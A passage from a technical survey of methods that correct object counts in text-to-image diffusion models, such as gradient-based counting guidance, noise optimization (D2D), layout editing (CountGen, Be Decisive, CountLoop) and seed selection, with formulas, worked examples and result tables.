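ATHENA's feedback variant counts the objects in a rough picture and then changes the prompt. A counter can also correct the generation more directly, through its gradient. If the estimated count changes smoothly with the picture, a program can calculate how each pixel affects it and trace that effect back to something earlier in the generation. Let $C$ be the estimated count, $L$ the error, $x$ the picture and $u$ whatever the program may change. Then

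$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial C}\cdot\frac{\partial C}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial u}$$

The first factor gives the direction of the error (too many or too few objects), and the other two convert it into a change in $u$. The program moves $u$ slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats. The methods below differ in their counter and their choice of $u$, but none of them changes the image model's weights.

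### Shifting the noise prediction

In *Counting Guidance for High Fidelity Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Kang, Galim and colleagues (2023) changed the denoiser's prediction in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Their counter, RCC, is a regression network that outputs a number without first locating the objects. It counts all prominent objects, regardless of type.

At each step, the program has a noisy latent $z_t$ and the predicted noise $\epsilon$. From these it estimates the clean latent:

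$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 0 for pure noise and close to 1 for a clean image. The program decodes $\hat z_0$ into a picture, and RCC estimates the count $C$. With $N$ as the requested count and $s$ as a strength setting, the loss and the correction are

$$L = \left(\frac{C-N}{N}\right)^2, \qquad \epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon + s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}L$$

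Suppose the prompt specifies six objects and RCC estimates four. The loss is $(-2/6)^2 = 0.11$, and its derivative with respect to $C$ is $2(4-6)/6^2 = -0.11$. If raising one number in the latent by 1 would raise the estimated count by 0.5, the gradient for that number is −0.056. With $s=1$ and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, the predicted noise changes by −0.039. Since the formula for $\hat z_0$ subtracts the noise, the clean value rises by 0.039, which moves the picture slightly toward more objects.

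Dividing by $N$ can weaken the guidance when many objects are requested. With four objects drawn and 18 requested, the derivative is only −0.09, so a shortfall of fourteen gives a weaker push than the shortfall of two in the example. This probably contributed to one failure that Kang and colleagues show, in which Stable Diffusion drew four suitcases for "eighteen suitcases" and guidance with $s=1$ added just one. Guidance with $s=3$ produced more suitcases but a worse picture, and $s=10$ badly distorted it. They got better results by letting $s$ grow with the requested count.

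Even so, the gains were small. On 680 prompts for one to twenty objects, the average error fell from 60% to 57% of the requested count with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 47% to 46% with version 2.1. The team chose the guidance strength using the same prompts, which favours their method a little. Guidance raised the time per picture from 12 to 27 seconds.

*D2D* (Yoo, Russakovsky and Zhu, 2025) reports an even smaller gain from Counting Guidance. On CoCoCount, a set of 200 prompts for two to ten objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an exact accuracy of 27.6% alone and 28.4% with Counting Guidance. CountGen, which corrects the layout, did much better in the same test.

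Prompts with several kinds of object need an extra step, because RCC would count oranges and eggs together. The program therefore uses the attention maps of the nouns to divide the picture between them. Stable Diffusion often attends to the same positions for both nouns and draws orange-coloured eggs, so Kang and colleagues first separate the maps with another loss:

$$L_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{p}\min_i M_i(p) - 0.1\sum_{p}\max_i M_i(p)$$

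$M_i(p)$ is the attention from position $p$ to noun $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A position with weights of 0.8 and 0.7 for two nouns adds 0.62 to the loss, while one with 0.8 and 0.1 adds 0.02. The program then assigns each position to the noun with the highest weight. For each noun, it hides the rest of the picture and counts the objects that remain.

This made the pictures match their prompts slightly better overall, but Kang and colleagues did not report whether it improved the counts for such prompts. When Yoo and colleagues tested prompts with two kinds of object, accuracy was 2.8% without guidance and 3.4% with it, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

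### Counting halfway and starting again

One difficulty is that the predicted clean image given to the counter is blurry early in sampling. Kang and colleagues chose a counter that ignores object type because these early predictions are too poor to identify individual objects. By the time the predictions are clearer, the layout is hard to change.

*CountDiffusion* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by restarting generation when the count is wrong. It denoises partway, predicts the finished picture in one jump, and uses Grounded SAM to count and outline the objects. In one example with 40 steps, the prediction showed the number and positions of the objects well enough after about 15. When it restarts, it uses the same noise and corrects the noun's attention during the early steps. It lowers the attention inside an object's outline to remove that object, or raises the attention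 in a free area to add one. It also copies the rest of the latent from the first attempt to keep the background stable.

The gradient comes from the attention values, so the counter doesn't need to be differentiable. The loss uses the strongest half of the attention values in the region. In the team's comparison, this gave 57% accuracy on CoCoCount, while a random half gave 42%. Smoothing the attention map first also helped. In one picture, smoothing concentrated the correction on a dog's head, and removing the head removed the whole dog.

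With SDXL, accuracy on CoCoCount rose from 34% to 59%. On 100 prompts with two or three kinds of object, accuracy rose from 5% to 31%. For these prompts, the program corrects each kind in a separate run and then averages the latents, because the losses conflicted when it corrected them together.

These gains are much larger than those of Counting Guidance. However, they are probably somewhat inflated, as with ATHENA, because Grounded SAM both directed the corrections and scored the results.

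### Counting finished pictures

A third option is to count only finished pictures, which has become practical because newer "distilled" models such as SD-Turbo can generate a picture in one or a few steps. *Detection-Driven Object Count Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses this approach to train its extra prompt token. The program generates a picture, calculates the count error, adjusts the token's vector, and repeats until the error is small enough.

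The gradient comes from CLIP-Count, a model that produces a density map, in which the values over the whole picture should add up to the number of objects. The sum is often wrong, because it depends on the viewpoint and on the objects' size and shape. Zafar and colleagues therefore rescale the map with the help of an object detector:

$$C = \lambda\sum_p \Phi(p), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{number of detected objects}}{\sum_p \Phi(p)}$$

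$\Phi(p)$ is the density at position $p$, and the program treats $\lambda$ as a constant when it calculates the gradient. Suppose the prompt specifies five objects, the density map adds up to 4.5 and the detector finds six. Without rescaling, the gradient would push the image toward more objects. With $\lambda = 6/4.5 \approx 1.33$, the estimate becomes six, and the gradient pushes the image toward one fewer. The detector's count therefore determines whether the program adds or removes objects, while the density map determines how it changes the image to do so.

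The rescaling was essential. On requests for up to nine objects, SD-Turbo alone scored 26.9%. It scored 24.0% with a fixed scale, 38.0% with rescaling based on the detector YOLO, and 45.6% with the detector DETR. The scoring was lenient because, for requests above two, the team accepted a count that was off by one, and only one of the two detectors had to agree.

Using both detectors also shows how far a picture adapts to the one that guided it. By YOLO's count, the average error was 3.04 objects for pictures guided by YOLO and 4.95 for those guided by DETR. By DETR's count, it was 3.42 for pictures guided by YOLO and 2.51 for those guided by DETR. SD-Turbo alone had errors of 10.32 by YOLO's count and 6.99 by DETR's, so most of the improvement carried over to the other detector.

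Reusing a trained token avoids the repeated drawing. When Zafar and colleagues tested this with requests for ten objects, reused tokens did better than plain SD-Turbo, scoring 6.11 for similar kinds of object and 6.61 for different ones. These scores appear to be average errors. If so, the token carries some information about number but is far from reliably producing exactly ten objects.

*YOLO-Count* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix the density map itself. Ordinary density maps put a small hill of fixed width at the centre of each object, and models trained on them tend to overcount large objects. YOLO-Count instead learns a "cardinality map", which spreads a value of 1 evenly over each object. A cat that covers 400 pixels has 1/400 in each pixel, and one that covers 90 has 1/90, so each cat adds up to 1. When the team shrank photographs by up to a factor of four, YOLO-Count's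 estimates stayed about as stable as those of a detector.

*YOLO-Count* used its counter to adjust a token for SDXL-Turbo, with up to 150 rounds per picture, and asked for 25, 50, 75 or 100 objects. People counted the objects in the results, and the errors were clearly smaller than with Counting Guidance, CountGen or token optimization with other counters. In one example with 100 marbles requested, the number in the picture rose from 58 to 102. In another with 25 green peas requested, it fell from 185 to 33, so the method gets close to the requested number but is not exact. The paper reports that the optimization takes 40 to 180 seconds per picture.

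### Turning a detector into a gradient

Yoo and colleagues compared detectors with regression models on real photographs and found that detectors made smaller counting errors when there were few objects, while regression models did better in crowds. A plausible reason is that a detector has to locate each object before counting it, which works well for separate objects but poorly for tiny or hidden ones. A regression model estimates how densely objects fill the picture, which suits a crowd, where being off by one hardly matters.

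A detector's count has no useful gradient. The detector proposes many boxes, gives each a confidence score and counts those above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and a box's confidence rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the count stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even when a change to the image brings a box closer to being counted.

D2D ("Detector-to-Differentiable") starts by smoothing the threshold. It works with logits, the raw scores $z_i$ that a sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns into confidences. The soft count is

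$$f = \sum_i \sigma\big(\beta(z_i-\tau_z)\big)$$

where $\tau_z$ is the threshold's logit (−1.39 for a confidence of 0.2) and $\beta=300$ makes the curve very steep. Each box adds almost exactly 1 if it is above the threshold and almost exactly 0 if it is below. This gives an accurate count, but it is still nearly flat away from the threshold. D2D therefore uses $f$ only to decide the direction and when to stop, and takes the gradient from another formula:

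$$L = \begin{cases}\sum_i \sigma\big(\beta(z_i-\tau_z)\big)(z_i-\tau_z) & \text{if } f>N\\[4pt] \sum_i \sigma\big(\beta(\tau_z-z_i)\big)(\tau_z-z_i) & \text{if } f<N\end{cases}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for six objects, and a detector proposes six boxes with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.1. The soft count is 4. The last two boxes have logits of −1.73 and −2.20, which are 0.35 and 0.81 below the threshold, so the loss is 1.16. Its gradient pushes both up equally and has no effect on the four counted boxes. If there were too many objects, the first line would push down all the counted boxes and have no effect on the rest.

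The program doesn't adjust the picture itself but the starting noise $x_T$. A small network $M$ proposes a new array, and the program mixes it with the original:

$$x_T' = 0.2\,x_T + 0.8\,M(x_T)$$

In each round, the model generates an image from $x_T'$, the detector scores it, and the program adjusts the weights of $M$. A second loss keeps the norm of the noise array close to that of ordinary random noise. The process stops when the soft count matches the request or when it reaches the round limit, which is usually 200 for prompts with one kind of object.

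Yoo and colleagues tested D2D mainly on SDXL-Turbo, using the detectors OWLv2 and YOLOv9. They used a different counter, CountGD, for the final scores. The table shows exact accuracy in per cent, averaged over four seeds. ReNO also optimizes the starting noise, but it does so for general quality and fit to the prompt and doesn't use a counter.

| Method | CoCoCount | One to ten objects | Two kinds of object | 11 to 20 objects |
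|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 27.4 | 20.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Token optimization | 35.1 | 23.3 | – | 3.9 |
| ReNO | 41.9 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| D2D with YOLOv9 | 52.8 | 36.7 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| D2D with OWLv2 | 55.6 | 43.7 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

For small numbers, this is a large gain. D2D took an average of 19 seconds per picture with OWLv2 and 11 with YOLOv9, compared with 0.16 seconds for SDXL-Turbo alone and about 103 for token optimization. It also improved other fast models, for example raising FLUX.1 [schnell] from 46% to 57% on CoCoCount. It is impractically slow with an ordinary multi-step model because the gradient has to pass back through every step. One picture of five cups took about seven minutes.

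The choice of loss strongly affects accuracy. Using the soft count directly as the quantity to correct gave only 32.0% on CoCoCount, while three regression counters reached 38% to 40% and YOLO-Count reached 44.4%. The small network matters almost as much. With the same kind of loss and the same number of rounds, adjusting the noise directly gave 43.3%, while using the network gave 53.9%.

### How much comes from trying again

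D2D generates many pictures for each prompt, so a fair comparison should let plain SDXL-Turbo do the same. Yoo and colleagues ran this test with one seed. For each CoCoCount prompt, they generated 45 pictures with SDXL-Turbo, which took as long as D2D, and used OWLv2 to pick the best. This gave 54.0%, compared with 59.0% for D2D. On their own prompts for one to ten objects, picking the best of 70 pictures gave 33.5%, compared with 41.0% for D2D.

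So most of the gain on CoCoCount can be achieved without any gradient. The 5-point difference there amounts to ten images, so it could be chance, but the 7.5-point difference on the larger set is less likely to be.

Making 45 attempts worked less well than expected. If each attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly be right. Either some prompts almost never produce the right count, whatever the noise, or OWLv2 often picked a wrong picture over a correct one. The second problem would also limit D2D, which uses the same detector.

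### When the counter accepts a bad picture

Optimization can change the counter's estimate without changing the number of objects. In one failure shown in *YOLO-Count*, the prompt asked for twelve birds on a beach. The estimate fell from 33.25 to 12.21, but the counter had missed small birds in the background.

The picture can also get worse as the count improves. Zafar and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the picture recognizable as the requested object. Without this penalty, early experiments with InstaFlow, another fast generator, gave correct counts but distorted colours or altered content. SD-Turbo didn't have this problem. D2D's mixing formula has a similar trade-off. Dropping the original noise entirely raised accuracy on CoCoCount from 55.5% to 62.5% but left patchy artefacts in the pictures, so keeping the array at the right length evidently doesn't make it behave like random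 noise.

The best protection is to have people count the objects. Yoo and colleagues had 22 volunteers do this for pictures from 50 prompts, without knowing which method had made each picture. The volunteers found the right number in 40% of D2D's pictures and 24% of SDXL-Turbo's, close to the 42% and 22% measured with CountGD. The average error fell from 3.42 objects with SDXL-Turbo to 1.76 with D2D. The sample is small, but it suggests that D2D's improvement is mostly real. Zafar and colleagues asked 50 people to compare pairs of pictures, and the participants preferred the optimized picture's count 88% of the time.

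### Adding objects and removing them

A gradient may be better at adjusting objects than at creating them, because it describes the effect of small changes, and no small change turns a bare patch of table into an apple. The results of Counting Guidance are consistent with this. In one success, it turned three tomatoes into four by splitting one in two, but it mostly failed with the eighteen suitcases.

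The methods that generate a new image in every round don't show the same weakness. Yoo and colleagues sorted SDXL-Turbo's images by their original error and checked what each method did with them. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Method | Too many objects, corrected | Too few objects, corrected | Already right, still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token optimization | 13.3 | 25.2 | 69.9 |
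| ReNO | 23.3 | 25.1 | 62.2 |
| D2D with OWLv2 | 40.1 | 41.8 | 72.6 |

D2D corrected images with too few objects about as often as images with too many, and token optimization was better at adding objects than at removing them. A change in the noise or the prompt can make the image model draw a whole new object, so the gradient doesn't have to build it pixel by pixel. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, though, because images with too many objects may have started further from the requested count.

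The last column shows that D2D spoiled more than a quarter of the pictures that already had the right number of objects, which can't be seen from the overall accuracy. This may be because the small network replaces most of the original noise before the detector has counted anything. Counting the objects in the original picture first, and leaving it alone if the number is right, should avoid much of this loss, as long as the detector counts correctly.

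Large requests still produce too many or too few objects. For 11 to 20 objects, SDXL-Turbo usually drew too many, and D2D roughly halved the error. But when the prompt asked for 19 or 20, the result was still off by 22 objects on average. Sheep, cows and books were among the worst cases, probably because they usually appear in flocks, herds and full shelves.

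## Correcting the model's own layout: CountGen

CountGen, which Binyamin and colleagues introduced in *Make It Count*, keeps the starting noise and edits the layout, whereas D2D searches for noise that leads to the right count. CountGen reads the layout from inside SDXL partway through generation, adds or removes objects until the number is right, and then generates the image again.

### Finding four cats in a half-finished picture

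For example, SDXL might be on course to draw four cats for the prompt "a photo of six cats". SDXL's noise levels run from 1,000 (pure noise) down to 0 (a clean image), and CountGen reads the layout at 500. It takes the cross-attention map of "cats" and keeps the positions where the map exceeds a threshold as the foreground. The foreground doesn't give the number of cats, because two cats that touch form a single region.

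The program therefore also takes a vector of self-attention features for each foreground position from one layer in the decoder (the second half of SDXL's U-Net). It then groups positions with similar vectors and counts each group as one cat.

This is the best evidence so far that SDXL separates objects internally. All the cats share the word "cats", so the prompt doesn't distinguish a position in one cat from a position in another. If the features only meant "cat", they would form one group. But self-attention features also reflect where a position lies in the picture, and location alone would be enough to separate cats that sit far apart, so cats that touch are more convincing evidence. CountGen's clustering program does the counting, so the result doesn't show that SDXL ever uses differences between the cats' features to count.

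Later work supports the choice of self-attention. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed *ISAC*, another method for drawing several objects, and found that self-attention shows separate objects early in sampling, whatever kind of object they are. Cross-attention maps are much worse at this. The cross-attention maps of two similar objects had an overlap of 0.805, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.305 for dissimilar objects.

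### From four cats to six

If CountGen had found eight cats, it would delete the two smallest. Adding cats is harder, because each new one needs a plausible place, size and shape. For this, Binyamin and colleagues trained a separate U-Net called ReLayout, which takes the masks of the existing objects and predicts a layout with one more object. Here CountGen runs it twice to go from four masks to six.

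SDXL generated ReLayout's training data, about 10,000 pairs of images that differ by one object. With the same starting noise, the prompts "four cats" and "five cats" usually give similar layouts, so such a pair shows where SDXL tends to put an extra cat. ReLayout therefore learns how SDXL tends to arrange objects instead of following hand-written rules.

### Drawing again

CountGen then generates the picture a second time and steers it toward the new layout with two tools. The first is a weighted cross-entropy loss on the cross-attention map. Let $M(p)$ be 1 if position $p$ lies inside any of the six masks and 0 if it doesn't, $A(p)$ the attention that $p$ gives to "cats", and $w_p$ a weight. The loss has the form

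$$L = -\sum_p w_p\Big[M(p)\ln A(p) + \big(1-M(p)\big)\ln\big(1-A(p)\big)\Big]$$

and the program shifts the latent slightly in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a position inside the fifth mask gives "cats" an attention of only 0.1. Ignoring the weight, it adds $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$ to the loss. If its attention rises to 0.6, it adds 0.51. A background position with an attention of 0.6 adds 0.92, so the loss also discourages cats outside the masks. Without weights, the background could dominate the sum simply because it covers more positions.

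This loss cannot tell two touching cats from one long one. The second tool, masked self-attention, helps with what the loss misses by restricting which positions exchange information:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d} + \log B\right)V$$

The entry of $B$ for a pair of positions is 1 if the first may take information from the second and 0 if the layout forbids it. Since $\log 1 = 0$, allowed pairs are unaffected. For a forbidden pair, $\log 0$ is minus infinity, so the softmax gives the pair a weight of exactly zero.

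### What people counted

The team tested CountGen on CoCoCount, a benchmark they made with 20 kinds of object from COCO, and on counting prompts from T2I-CompBench, an older benchmark of complicated prompts. People counted the objects in the generated images. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, published the work in 2025, but these figures for exact accuracy (in per cent) come from the June 2024 preprint.

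| Method | CoCoCount | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 26 | 29 |
| SDXL with random masks | 30 | 35 |
| DALL-E 3 | 38 | 36 |
| CountGen | 54 | 48 |

CountGen doubled SDXL's accuracy on CoCoCount, but DALL-E 3 matched or slightly outperformed CountGen for two and three objects. CountGen's advantage is at mid-range counts, and results on NumBench show how far it declines at large counts.

Random masks can also supply the right number of objects, but they improved accuracy by only 4 and 6 points. So most of CountGen's gain depends on which regions SDXL is given to fill, not just how many. Random masks may do worse because they conflict with the layout that the starting noise favours, or because they are poor layouts in themselves, with awkward shapes or objects too close together. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

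Other teams have found smaller gains. *Be Decisive* (Dahary, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 0.772 for CountGen and 0.746 for SDXL on T2I-CompBench prompts with one kind of object. These are F1 scores, which are lenient. By the usual definition, a picture with four of six requested cats gets $2\cdot4/(4+6) = 0.8$, so a large gain in exact accuracy can look small. Lenient scoring doesn't explain the results in *CountLoop* (Mondal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), which reports 50.0% for CountGen and 42.1% for SDXL on CoCoCount, but 19.8% and 44.0% on T2I-CompBench. The second result reverses the order that people had found. Mondal and colleagues used an automatic detector, but it seems unlikely that the detector alone could cause such a large reversal.

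### Layouts planned from outside

A simpler way to get six regions is to have a language model write down six boxes before generation starts, as LMD (2023) does. The image model then has to follow the boxes, either through guidance during sampling or through extra training. GLIGEN (2023) uses extra training to add an encoder that turns each box into vectors the denoiser can use.

Counting is easy in the planning stage, since a program can check that the list has six entries. But the right number of boxes does not guarantee the right number of objects. *MALeR* (2025) notes that layout-guided methods often draw unintended objects outside the boxes. According to Mondal and colleagues, language models also often arrange many objects in a rigid grid, which they attribute to the models' weak spatial reasoning and to writing one item after another.

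Even with good boxes, neighbouring objects can blend because they exchange information through self-attention. *Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) measured this exchange in pictures with several characters. With two characters, each attended more strongly to the other (0.1168 per position) than to the background (0.1037). With three, the figures were 0.1360 and 0.1001. This doesn't prove that the exchange is harmful, since similar things should attend to each other to some degree, but it shows that there is a lot of it to block.

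Bounded Attention, an earlier method from Dahary's group, blocks it. It needs a box or mask for each object and applies two rules:

- In cross-attention, a position inside an object may attend only to the words that describe that object.
- In self-attention, it may attend to its own object and to the background but not to any other object.

Suppose a position in the first cat gives 40% of its self-attention to its own cat, 35% to the second cat and 25% to the floor. Under the second rule, the weight on the second cat becomes zero, and the weights on the first cat and the floor grow to 62% and 38%. The second cat then no longer directly affects how the first one looks. For six identical cats, the first rule changes little because they all depend on the same word, so the separation has to come from self-attention.

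Masking alone doesn't make a cat appear in an empty box. Bounded Attention therefore alternates denoising steps with guidance steps, which adjust the latent $z_t$:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - \eta\,\nabla_{z_t}\big(L_{\text{cross}} + L_{\text{self}}\big)$$

The two losses are low when an object's cross-attention and self-attention are concentrated inside its own mask, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The masks stay on during these steps. Without them, similar cats would attend to each other while the loss pushed their attention apart, and this conflict can damage the picture.

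### CountLoop: revising the plan

CountLoop revises its first plan, since that plan may fail. The language model Qwen3 first writes a graph that lists every object with its position, depth and colour, along with relations such as "below" and minimum distances. A program turns the graph into boxes. SDXL, with GLIGEN's layout encoder, then works on one object at a time so that the objects can't blend. The IP-Adapter add-on passes the look of each object on to the next. Afterwards, SDXL combines the objects and fills in the background.

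Grounding DINO counts the result, another model rates its looks, and the program combines the two. With $C$ as the detected count, $N$ as the requested count and $a$ as the rating from 0 to 1, the score is

$$S = 0.6\,\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{|C-N|}{N}\right) + 0.4\,a$$

If the detector finds 28 of 30 cups and the rating is 0.7, the score is 0.84. The loop ends only when $S$ reaches 0.85 and the count is exactly right. In this case, Qwen3 writes comments such as "only 28 cups detected", and the program edits the graph and tries again. Two rounds were usually enough. Getting the right count took an average of 28 seconds for 10 objects and 120 seconds for 100.

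The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Mondal and colleagues report. The second set of prompts is their own and specifies large numbers of one kind of object.

| Method | CoCoCount | Large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 42.1 | 24.5 |
| LMD | 29.8 | 28.6 |
| CountGen | 50.0 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 39.6 |
| CountLoop | 93.3 | 55.0 |

The lead on CoCoCount is very large but probably inflated, as with ATHENA's feedback variant, because Grounding DINO both determines when the loop can stop and scores the final images.

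The figures for large numbers are also hard to believe if they measure exact counts. Mondal and colleagues describe these prompts as asking for 30 to 200 objects, and SDXL reportedly gets a quarter of them right. Yet Zhao and colleagues had people count the objects and found that GPT-4o drew ten correctly only one time in eight. The appendix by Mondal and colleagues gives a range that starts at one object, so easy requests may explain part of SDXL's score, or the measure may count near misses as correct. Thirty people rated how well the pictures matched their prompts, giving CountLoop 4.6 out of 5 and GPT-4o 4.0, but nobody counted the objects.

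CountLoop's planning graph and object-by-object drawing each seem to help. Accuracy on CoCoCount was 65.8% with neither, 77.3% with only the graph, and 80.4% with only the drawing method. All of these variants went through the same detector, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the comparison with other methods.

### When the boxes and the noise disagree

The starting noise influences the layout, so a plan made without regard to the noise may put floor where a cat is about to form and place the cat elsewhere. Guidance then has to suppress one cat and create another. Both may appear if the guidance is too weak, but making it too strong worsens the picture by pushing the latent toward values that were rare in the denoiser's training. Dahary and colleagues think this conflict is a main weakness of planned layouts.

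*Be Decisive* takes the layout from the noise instead. Like CountGen, it reads features inside SDXL, but it starts at the first denoising step and updates the layout as the picture develops. A small network turns the features into a vector $S(p)$ for each of 64 × 64 positions, so that positions in the same object get similar vectors. The team trained it on triplets of positions, where $p$ and $p^+$ lie in the same object and $p^-$ lies in a different one or in the background:

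$$L = \sum \max\Big(0,\; \text{sim}\big(S(p),S(p^-)\big) - \text{sim}\big(S(p),S(p^+)\big) + 0.5\Big)$$

If the similarity is 0.9 within a cat and 0.7 between two cats, the triplet adds 0.3 to the loss. Once the similarity between the cats falls below 0.4, the triplet adds nothing. The training set had only about 1,500 SDXL images. The team kept those with wrong counts so that the network would learn what SDXL is about to generate rather than what the prompt specifies.

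The next step uses the requested count to set the number of clusters. For six cats, the program divides the positions into seven clusters and treats the one that covers most of the picture's border as background. The other six become the masks for Bounded Attention. After each of the first 15 of 50 denoising steps, guidance adjusts the latent so that its next layout agrees with these clusters. Without this adjustment, two cats may form inside one cluster, or a cat may grow across a cluster boundary that keeps moving.

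Dahary and colleagues compared the method with others on T2I-CompBench. The first two columns of the table give F1 scores for the number of objects. The last column measures how much the layout varies between seeds, where 0 means it never changes. LMD+ is a version of LMD that uses GLIGEN's trained layers.

| Method | One kind | Several kinds | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.746 | 0.676 | – |
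| Planned boxes with Bounded Attention | 0.659 | 0.603 | 0.408 |
| LMD+ | 0.885 | 0.898 | 0.408 |
| Be Decisive | 0.837 | 0.723 | 0.718 |

Bounded Attention with planned boxes did worse than SDXL with no layout. This fits the idea that planned layouts conflict with the noise, since the same masking worked much better with layouts taken from the noise. But LMD+ also imposes planned boxes, and its counts were by far the best. Its extra training probably makes the difference, because a model that has learned to follow boxes doesn't need guidance to counteract the noise at every step. So an imposed layout can produce the right number of objects, but it has drawbacks, which are visible in the last column and in how the pictures look.

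In a study with 32 participants, people picked the pictures that were realistic and matched prompts for three or four similar animals. Be Decisive made 90% of the pictures they picked when it was compared with LMD+. Compared with CountGen on five prompts with one kind of object, it made 53%, which is practically a tie. CountGen can't handle prompts with several kinds of object, so Be Decisive's main advantage over it is that it works on a wider range of prompts.

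The noise-based layout still depends heavily on guidance. In a smaller study with ten prompts, people accepted 83.2% of the full method's pictures but only 1.6% of those made without guidance. This would be expected if the noise often leads to a layout with the wrong number of objects, and dividing it into six clusters doesn't change that. Be Decisive reduces the conflict over where objects go, but not over how many there are. The method is also slow, taking 77 seconds per picture compared with 7 for SDXL, and objects can come out in odd sizes in cluttered scenes, such as one with ten apples.

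### When objects overlap

All of these methods work best when each object has its own region. In a crowded picture, the boxes overlap, and a position in the overlap belongs to two cats at once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OverLayBench*, identified two causes of failure in layout-guided models: large overlaps, and overlapping objects that resemble each other. Both occur when a prompt asks for many cats in a small space.

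Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Multiple Objects from Dense and Occluded Layouts*, call the result "instance ownership collapse". The boxes may be correct and the picture may look plausible at first glance, but the cats have merged and can't be counted. They say this happens because overlapping objects exchange information freely through attention, and because objects that are mostly hidden have little influence on training. For example, if a cat in front covers 400 positions and only 40 positions of the cat behind it are visible, a loss that treats all visible positions equally gives the front cat ten times the weight.

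The remedy has two parts, one for each cause. The first adds a bias to the attention scores, which favours exchange within a region and weakens it between objects. This bias is softer than the masks in Bounded Attention. A bias of −2, for example, would multiply a pair's weight by about 0.14 before the softmax rescales the weights, whereas a mask would make it zero. A soft bias seems sensible where objects overlap, because it is unclear which object a position belongs to and a mask could cut it off from the right one. The second part changes the training loss to give more weight to objects that are more hidden. This requires "amodal" training data, which give the full shape of each object, including the parts behind others.

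The team also built OverlapDepth-45K, a collection of densely overlapping scenes. The results tracker WorkDL lists Ngo and colleagues with an exact accuracy of 15.3% on 1,000 OverlapDepth-45K test images, 58% on CoCoCount when the detector YOLOv9 counts the objects, and 65% on the T2I-CompBench counting prompts when people count them. WorkDL gives no baselines, so the figures don't show how much the remedy improves the model. The much lower accuracy on OverlapDepth-45K does show that the method has more trouble with crowded scenes than with ordinary prompts.

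Other recent work also points to attention and training data. *OcclusionFormer* (2026) presents a model that takes the front-to-back order of the objects as an input. Removing the separation between objects in attention harmed the model more than any other change. Removing the front-to-back order also made overlaps less accurate, because two flat boxes don't show which object is in front. In *OverLay++*, Aggarwal, Grover and colleagues (2026) argue that existing training sets contain too few crowded scenes. They built a training set of about 500,000 images with an average of 6.6 objects each, and existing layout-guided models consistently improved when trained on it. That average is still far below the crowd sizes that NumBench tests.

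## Starting noise that favours certain counts

Methods that read a layout from the starting noise assume that the noise already favours a particular layout. If so, some starting noise should produce four objects more reliably than other noise. *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The researchers used each of five seeds to generate 480 pictures from prompts asking for four objects, and had a vision-language model count the objects. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0% of its pictures, and the other four in 28.3% to 31.9%. The best seed's lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the other four could be.

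Layout probably explains why some seeds produce the right count more often than others. Some tend to place objects in a two-by-two arrangement, which suits four objects, while others squeeze them into a small area, where some go missing. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a related effect on a smaller scale in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*. Certain patches of the noise trigger an object, and moving such a patch usually moves the object with it.

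Choosing good seeds helps only a little. Li and colleagues generated 30,000 pictures using 100 seeds, kept the three best seeds for each number from two to six, and tested them on new kinds of object. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 43.0%. The gain came from requests for three objects (43.3% to 62.5%) and four (29.2% to 39.2%), while the results for two, five and six changed by less than two points.

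Zhao and colleagues go further, arguing that the starting noise largely decides how many objects appear, and that larger models and more training data therefore don't fix miscounting.

### Line drawings on a grey background

Testing this claim requires many training pictures with correct counts. Photographs are a poor source because they are hard to label reliably. In a small comparison, the counting model CountGD gave the correct count for 98% of simple pasted drawings but only 84% of cluttered scenes.

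Zhao and colleagues therefore built a synthetic dataset, GrayCount250. FLUX.1-dev generated black line drawings of animals, foods, flowers and other things, and people selected 250 good ones. A program then pasted copies of a drawing at random, without overlap, onto a grey canvas of 512 × 512 pixels. The program set the number of copies, from 1 to 50, so the count label is always correct. The test prompts asked for rabbits, which were not in any training set, and ten pictures were generated for each number.

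The program shrinks the drawings when it has to fit more of them, so a model could learn to draw smaller rabbits instead of more rabbits. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, since exact accuracy was 22.8% with varied sizes and 20.0% with uniform sizes.

### More data and larger models

The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion weights), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion) and FLUX.1-dev (12 billion) with LoRA, which trains small added weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The table gives the mean absolute error on the rabbits.

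| Training images | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.3 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 50,000 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 500,000 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 |

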